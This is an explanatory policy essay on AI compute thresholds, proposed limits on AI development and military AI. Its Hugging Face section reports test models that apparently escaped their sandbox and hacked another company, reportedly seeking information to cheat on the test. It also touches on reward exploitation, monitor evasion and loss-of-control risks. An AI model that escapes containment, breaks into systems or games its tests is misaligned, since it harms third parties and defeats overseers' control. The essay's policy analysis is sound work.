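AI laws in Europe and the United States use thresholds much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, to decide who must report to the authorities. A company may train a model with any amount of computing power, but above a certain number of operations it has to publish safety plans, test for dangerous abilities or report accidents. The Convention's ban on chemical weapons still applies below its thresholds, whereas a company whose models all stay below California's threshold has no duties under the state's frontier AI law, whatever those models can do. Ordinary criminal law still applies to anyone who uses them to hack or kill.

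### Five rules and their lines

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says it inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that all three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The table gives each threshold in FLOP of training compute.

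| Rule | Line | Duties above it | Below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data for general-purpose models; the Commission can designate a smaller model |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. With revenue over $500 million, also publish a safety framework and send the state risk assessments | No duties, but the state encourages incident reports |
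| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26, and revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | No duties |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Modelled on California's | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No duties |
| US executive order (2023, revoked in January 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the federal government about training, security and safety tests | No reports |

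CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts New York's flat 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with the deadlines in California and the EU's code of practice, which depend on how serious the incident is. California normally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The European threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses unusual risk. A company can contest that presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its size, training data, test results and number of users. An independent scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model. These powers could nearly close the gap, but the Commission has to notice the model first, and companies below the threshold don't have to run the tests that would show it was dangerous. The Act also regulates some uses of AI, such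 as hiring, regardless of compute, though it excludes military systems.

California's legislators knew that their compute threshold would leave a gap. They wrote in the opening section of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might need another law. Governor Gavin Newsom had been blunter in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with the same 10^26 threshold. He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold but places lighter requirements on the companies above it.

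The legislators said they left smaller models out to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Of the four explanations for gaps in arms control, this reason is closest to usefulness, except that the government wanted to protect an industry instead of a weapon.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

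Training compute can be estimated as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model applies 37 billion of its parameters to each token. Its training compute was therefore 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one.

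A company can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, so it knows whether the law will apply. Nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do until it exists. The best-known defence of compute thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), rests on such practical advantages. Compute is easy to measure, it roughly tracks capability, and very large amounts are so expensive that a high threshold affects only the richest developers. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and basing the developer's obligations on the results.

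A compute threshold also has an advantage over testing, because it covers a model whatever its abilities are. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a legal article, points out that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities not seen in earlier ones. Tests can miss these because they find only the abilities their designers thought of.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Some large models are harmless, some small ones may be dangerous, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. They expect other laws to deal with some of the dangerous small models. That expectation is reasonable in the EU, which has other AI rules, but much less so in a state whose main AI safety law applies only above the compute threshold.

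### Why a model with low training compute can be capable

Critics of compute thresholds think training compute is too weak a proxy even for a first filter. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation assumes progress comes mainly from bigger pretraining runs. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The assumption used to be fair, because pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when governments first adopted these thresholds, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Since then, developers have found several other ways to make a model more capable.

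In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one and picks up some of its abilities. SB 53 counts the compute used for a model's original training run and for later changes to that model, but it doesn't mention the compute used to train a larger teacher model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, was meant to cover distilled copies of frontier models.

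Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task, and usually needs far less compute than the original run. SB 53 counts fine-tuning compute toward its threshold, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. But a company that fine-tunes someone else's model counts as a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. The European Commission's guidelines set a lower threshold, treating a company that modifies a model as its new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute.

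Users can also use more computation when they run a model, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, and training compute does not include this. If a model solves a certain kind of problem only 3 per cent of the time, 100 independent attempts give it about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97^100). Repeated attempts help most when someone can easily check which one worked, as with breaking into a computer.

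Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, has published figures that show how much the later stages of training can add. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. These comparisons suggest that the size of a model's first training run is an unreliable guide to its capabilities, although they use loss rather than compute, and SB 53 does count the compute used in the later stages.

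### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Kaplan released those figures on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also said there that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. According to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that many had used far less and that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. The 10^26 figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

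California set a training-compute threshold to identify the best models in the world, but several of those models fell below it.

Anthropic probably can't avoid SB 53 entirely. According to a reply to the forum post, the disclosure doesn't rule out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP, and one such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. But most of the law's duties apply to each frontier model separately. A developer must publish a report when it releases a "frontier model" and must report incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models. Anthropic could therefore legally release a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP without a report. It publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, but a less careful company might not.

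The disclosure also weakens the claim that compute is easy to check. The developer can easily check it from its own records. Outside analysts had to guess because they can't work it out from the finished model, and their guesses were too high.

### Lowering the line to 10^25

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to a tenth of its current level, which would match the EU's. By October a federal bill Anthropic had written, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the proposed threshold was about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP he associated with leading models,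 according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Kaplan's post four days later made that comparison look badly out of date. If frontier Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, they used less than ten times a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Sacks's argument about the number of companies is stronger. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. They also considered a moving threshold, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would add only about 14 to 16 models a year. However, a model could then drop out of the rules because someone else trained a bigger one, even though it was still just as dangerous.

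A revenue test is another way to spare small companies, but it would let a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell train a frontier model with few legal duties. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, another LessWrong post, calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded a company of that kind. The federal bill it describes would remove the revenue test for basic duties, so a developer would have to report incidents from the day it crossed the compute threshold. Heavier duties would depend on revenue or spending, and roughly five companies would be in the top tier. This seems a sensible way to divide the burden, provided the compute threshold is set at the right level.

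### What models below the lines can do

The best evidence of danger comes from models between the European and Californian thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that in October 2025 outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26, including ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to exceed it soon. Claude was therefore probably still below the Californian threshold then. Yet Anthropic reported that in September a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with Claude doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded.

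The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added extra safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. No one has shown that the model could give that much help.

Some capable models fall below both thresholds. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3, and in January 2025 R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Models trained with less compute can also have weak safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment notes that DeepSeek's later models would also fall below California's threshold, although in U.S. government tests they were far easier to hijack or trick into harmful answers than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

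OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a more reassuring case. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and change them. OpenAI said that training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At about 10^15 operations a second, that is at most 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and probably around half that. Before releasing the model in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "high" risk level. So at that time, a model under both compute thresholds seemed less dangerous than the frontier.

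The difficulty with a compute threshold is that small models soon match the performance of earlier frontier models. In August 2025, Epoch estimated that the best open models able to run on one expensive gaming graphics card matched the best models in the world from six to twelve months earlier. That December, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models of any size lagged by four to eight months. Both estimates rely mostly on general tests, so the lag in hacking or biology could differ. Developers have kept releasing small models, including Alibaba's first open-weight Qwen4 model, which came out in December 2026 and can run on a card with 24 gigabytes of memory, according to 自由時報.

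If that lag has held, the laws work better as an early warning than as a barrier. A government can use a report on a frontier model's capabilities to estimate what people will be able to run at home about a year later. It can use that year to fix software or tighten controls on laboratory supplies, but nobody will have to report anything when small models reach the same capabilities.

Specialised biological models are a separate problem because they need much less compute than chatbots. Evo 2, a model trained on the genomes of many species, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which works out at about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. In September 2025 researchers reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of about 300 designs worked. These viruses can't infect people, and Evo's developers had deliberately left viruses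 that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data.

The 2023 executive order would easily have covered Evo 2, since its threshold for biological models was 10^23 operations. SB 53 probably wouldn't cover such a model at any level of compute, because it applies only to a "foundation model", which must be trained on broad data and designed for general use. This may be the clearest gap, because the federal government had a rule for such models and dropped it.

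### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing the hacking skills of two models when they escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself disclosed the hack. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

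California passed SB 53 partly to learn about events like this hack, but the state said it did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The state could have meant the threshold for compute or for harm. OpenAI later asked for the law to cover models in training and evaluation, which suggests that the models may instead have been exempt because the company hadn't released them.

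The text of the law makes the third explanation unlikely. A model doesn't have to be on sale to count as a frontier model, and the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. Compute is also an unlikely explanation. In 2025, outside analysts already placed models from a few companies, including OpenAI, above 10^26 operations, but OpenAI's smaller models could be below that threshold.

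That leaves the definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four parts.

| What the law counts as a critical safety incident | Whether the hack qualified |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No reported harm on this scale |
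| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The first three parts exclude the hack regardless of how much compute the models used, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

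The hack might have qualified only under the fourth part, because that part doesn't require actual harm. The exception for tests may not apply, since OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of the company. Models that secretly look for the answers to a test are arguably deceiving the people who set it. But a lawyer could argue that escaping through a software flaw is a break-in rather than a deception, and that one hack with limited damage doesn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state's conclusion is defensible, but the wording didn't require it.

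On the published facts, the harm requirement is the best explanation. The legislature's amendments had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way no user had asked for, if this clearly increased the risk of a serious disaster. That wording fits the Hugging Face hack much better, and Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, says Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

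### Why OpenAI had to report the hack in Europe

OpenAI also told the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, about the hack. The hack was reportable under the EU AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026).

The European definition of a serious incident is much wider than California's. It includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and doesn't require dozens of victims or a billion dollars of damage. The code of practice that OpenAI signed in 2025 also lists cyberattacks among the serious security breaches that a company must report within five days. The European compute threshold is a tenth of California's, but that probably made no difference in this case.

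Herbosch warns that future incidents may not be reportable. One likely weakness is that the Act's duties apply to companies that put a model on the European market. A developer that kept a dangerous model for its own research might argue that it had nothing to report, even if the model escaped.

### Proposed changes to the Californian law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen the law. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information. The Hugging Face hack would clearly fit that description. OpenAI also wants the law to require stronger cybersecurity while models are in development.

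OpenAI's proposal may be partly self-interested. OpenAI says its own new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an expert who thinks smaller competitors would struggle to afford similar ones. But the compute threshold would exempt most small competitors from the new duties, since the proposal is about frontier models. For the same reason, the change would close the gap for harmless escapes by large models but not for those by any model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

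Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* that Anthropic wants to go further and let California ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk. On 18 November, Newsom's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Ziosi also urges the state to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

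SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Among other things, the department must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. Anthropic's disclosure gives it a strong reason to recommend lowering the compute threshold in its first report. The required review doesn't include the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to consider changing the harm threshold without waiting for a recommendation.

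## Proposals to limit AI development, and what they would leave out

California's SB 53 lets a company train a model of any size if it publishes the required reports. Some proposals would instead forbid some training or slow it down. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such plans, found that most of the draft treaties among them set a training-compute threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), an early draft, took some of its principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. By late 2026, senior people at the leading AI companies were also arguing about limits, but wanted to measure quite different things.

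### A ban on training above 10^24 operations

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build such a system safely, which could take decades.

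Nobody could train a model using more than 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and a smaller run would need neither. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of an existing model, because developers could otherwise easily use such training to get around the ban.

This ban starts at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b exceeded that limit. So did Evo 2, the biological model that SB 53 probably wouldn't cover, although the draft makes exceptions for safe, specialised AI. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

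To enforce the ban, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 "H100-equivalents" together outside a monitored facility. That is the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10^15 operations a second each, 16 chips would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an unmonitored cluster could hardly break the ban by itself. But it could pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week, and a run of that size would need approval. The ban would therefore be much easier to enforce than the approval rule for medium-sized runs.

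Chips are easier to inspect than code, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and only a few factories make them. But some chips are in military data centres, where inspectors would learn other secrets, as Coe and Vaynman's model predicts.

Under the draft, people could keep using existing models. It treats those models as safe enough, which was easier to believe in November 2025 than after the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. The exemption will also cover more capable models the longer governments wait to sign.

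### Why the draft also restricts research

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of *r* each year, the time until a model needs only a hundredth of today's compute is

*t* = log(100) / log(*r*) years

Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which is 100 times the MIRI limit. Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3 for *r*, at which a hundredfold reduction in training compute would take about 4.2 years. Other estimates of *r* go as high as 60, which would shorten that to just over a year. A company could then legally train a model as good as those 2026 models, with approval. The same reduction would bring a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP down to 10^22, where it would need no approval.

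Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. If progress continued for long enough, home computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

The coalition would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, this ban uses a purpose criterion, so it applies even to an experiment on one chip. In principle, it closes much of the gap that the compute threshold leaves. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) instead suggests an international agency that could lower the compute limit as algorithms improved. That would avoid policing ideas, but each reduction would subject more people and computers to regulation.

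A ban on research is hard to check, but Scher and colleagues think governments could do it because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments could interview these people and protect whistleblowers. Approved training runs could use only listed methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden work. These checks seem plausible for human researchers in countries that cooperate, but they would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves, because governments could not interview every copy of a program.

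### How training limits lose force

Peter Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, examined what could make such a regime unworkable before governments decide they want it. The table draws on his *The Closing Window* (2026).

| Development | Effect on a training limit | Possible responses | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training spread over many sites | Small, legal clusters carry out a large run together | Limit their memory or size; look for suspicious internet traffic; use intelligence agencies | With difficulty |
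| Better algorithms | A dangerous model needs less compute | Lower the threshold; restrict research | Almost impossible |
| Running models for longer, or wholly new methods | Models gain abilities without a large training run | Monitor how people run models on large clusters | Almost impossible |
| Chips that nobody tracks | Hidden clusters grow | Require chips to report their location; rent computing power to small buyers instead of selling them chips | With difficulty |

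The first development directly threatens the 16-chip rule, because a hundred clusters of 16 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week at full speed if they could exchange data quickly enough. Companies and smaller groups are still publishing methods for doing this.

If someone trained a dangerous model before any limit existed, governments would have to monitor every small cluster that could run it, which Barnett thinks might be prohibitively difficult. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. As with cyber weapons, a government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy, because the parameters of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

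He recommends some more modest steps now, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, and making companies report what their models can do. These would keep a halt possible without imposing one. He admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning would apply in almost any year, so it is more persuasive for tracking chips than for banning training.

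### Pretraining loss as a speed limit

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on how well a model predicts text, rather than on compute. He would measure this after pretraining, before developers teach the model to solve problems or follow instructions.

The model reads text it has not seen before and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average penalty for the tokens that actually came next:

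loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln(*p*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position *i*. A correct token that the model gave a 90 per cent chance adds 0.11 to the sum, and one it gave a 50 per cent chance adds 0.69. Perplexity, the other common measure, is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2, so on average it is as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. A lower loss means better predictions, so a limit on loss would forbid models whose loss was below a set value.

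*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI tested 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

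Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the 2026 rate, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better, for instance by finding a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He has not said exactly where the first limit should be.

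A limit on loss has one big advantage over a limit on compute. If a company finds a better algorithm, it can train a stronger model with the same compute and stay under the compute limit, but the model's loss will fall closer to the loss limit.

### What a limit on loss would miss

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. This can make a model much more capable while barely changing its pretraining loss. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan used OpenAI's own models to show this in his reply on 4 December. The figures come from Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

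| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published graph shows little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. A limit set in 2023 would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Such a limit would matter more now, because OpenAI's pretraining has since improved quickly.

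Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning. The SALT I freeze on launchers similarly gave both superpowers a reason to put more warheads on each missile. Anthropic also pointed out that developers could use the delay to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Reinforcement learning has safety problems of its own, so the limit could make the models it still allows riskier. Scher and colleagues note that reasoning models are especially prone to exploiting unintended ways to score well, and OpenAI's models were reportedly trying to cheat on a test when they broke into Hugging Face.

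A developer could also cheat by making its model's measured perplexity too high. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model might be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who wrote the paper, expect subtler tricks in practice. If a company made its model give one token in every hundred a probability a thousand times too low, the measured loss would rise by ln(1000)/100, or about 0.07. A model with a true loss of 0.69, in the range that concerns Pachocki, would measure 0.76. An auditor might catch this by inspecting the training data, or by training the model briefly to recover what the company had hidden.

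Different companies' figures aren't directly comparable either. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so each token is easier to predict, according to Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. OpenAI employees replied that they could easily adjust for this. They are probably right, since a shared test could divide the total penalty by the number of characters instead of tokens.

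Larsen and colleagues still support the limit as a first step, because it would somewhat slow the growth of capabilities and developers could add rules for later training. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. Someone could steal these algorithms, or a company that abandoned the limit could use them all at once.

### Waiting periods and capped shares

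Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with three measurements: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the results. These measurements would catch both o3 and GPT-4.5, and would not exempt a model because it was trained with little compute. But a company can test a model's final abilities only after training it, and Barnett points out that by then nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted.

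Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has outlined a law that includes a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to help develop later ones. He fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster, but he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, and Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh 2026).

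The waiting period applies only to some uses of a model, so a company could go ahead with the others. It also covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company a few months behind could use its newest model for research immediately and catch up.

Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment (Gangwar 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei considers the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). For the same reason, a company can't delay alone for long without losing its lead.

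In the last of these plans, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Companies would then limit the share of their computing power that goes to "capabilities" research, which includes any work that makes AI more capable, even if the work also makes AI safer.

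In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts with 64 per cent of its compute going to capabilities research and 19 per cent to serving customers. Another 2 per cent counts as capabilities work because the company trains on those customers' conversations. Capping capabilities work at 15 per cent of compute would reduce it from 66 per cent, a factor of 4.4. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by a year. They say this is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable, such as the MIRI treaty.

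This rule covers work that the other limits miss, including small experiments, new algorithms and reinforcement learning. But it limits only the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, so the amount can still grow. A company whose total compute grew by a factor of 4.4 would be doing as much capabilities research as before the rule. If its compute doubled every year, it would reach that point in just over two years.

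The plan is for frontier companies. Smaller companies, universities and people who modify open models at home would presumably fall outside it, as would any frontier company that refused to join. A start-up with no customers may spend nearly all its compute on research, so capping that share at 15 per cent would leave most of its chips idle. But exempting such laboratories would let a large company get round the rule by paying one of them to do its research. The plan's website lists the use of outside compute among the main ways a company could misreport, and suggests that companies explicitly declare that they are not doing this. It also estimates that stronger auditing could keep the error in the published figures to about 6 per cent.

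### Whether leaving smaller systems out is a mistake

Scher and colleagues deliberately leave out small systems. They think humanity could probably survive biological attacks, mass unemployment and wars made worse by AI, but might not survive AI that escaped human control. If the purpose is to prevent loss of control, leaving out a small model that helps criminals write scam emails is not a gap, just as leaving rifles out of New START was not a gap.

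This defence works only if smaller systems can't cause a loss of control themselves or help to build something that could. The MIRI draft addresses this condition by restricting research. Pachocki's limit doesn't address it, at least when developers apply the limit only to pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to build still smarter systems despite the limit. If so, the models the limit allows could lead to the loss of control it is meant to prevent.

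Other people worry more about the harm existing systems do, such as the cyberattacks hackers carried out with Claude in 2025. A ban on new training runs would leave all of these systems available. Rules on use, tighter controls on laboratory supplies and faster fixes for software flaws would reduce the harm whatever the size of the model, and would not require a treaty with China.

Scher and colleagues consider defences like these worthwhile but insufficient. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and extremely hard to stop. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have the new tools first. This is a good reason not to rely on defences alone against superintelligence. It also strengthens the case for separate rules on small biological models, because a model that helps someone engineer a disease this hard to stop is dangerous even if it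 took less than 10^22 FLOP to train.

Liability law already covers smaller companies and needs no compute threshold, but it is of little use against an anonymous person who downloads an open model and removes its safeguards. Amodei wants liability law to remain alongside new legislation, so that a developer that fails to take reasonable care pays for the damage, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government act against a model only in cases of imminent, catastrophic risk, as reported in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), so lesser harms would be left to other laws.

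A halt on AI development and work on defenses could complement each other. Small models have been matching the frontier after about a year, so people who repair software or screen DNA orders are always preparing for new capabilities. Defenders could catch up if a halt covered research as well as large training runs, because small models would eventually stop improving. If it covered only large runs, small models would keep improving for as long as researchers kept finding better algorithms.

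## Military AI: autonomous weapons and nuclear command

A halt on training large AI models would hardly affect the weapons armies already use, because a program that steers a drone into a tank can run on a computer the size of a credit card. Governments discuss military AI in separate talks and have found it much easier to agree about nuclear weapons than about drones. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents said that humans must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. Two years later, a conference in Geneva failed to start negotiations on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

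### The nuclear pledge

After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China published an equivalent sentence. This is a political statement, not a treaty. Neither president signed it, it includes no verification, and either country can abandon it without notice.

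The United States, Britain and France had already made a wider promise in 2022, to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. About 60 countries endorsed a document repeating the idea at a conference on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. China may have had other objections to the document, but the sentence Xi accepted two months later covers only the decision itself, not the information behind it.

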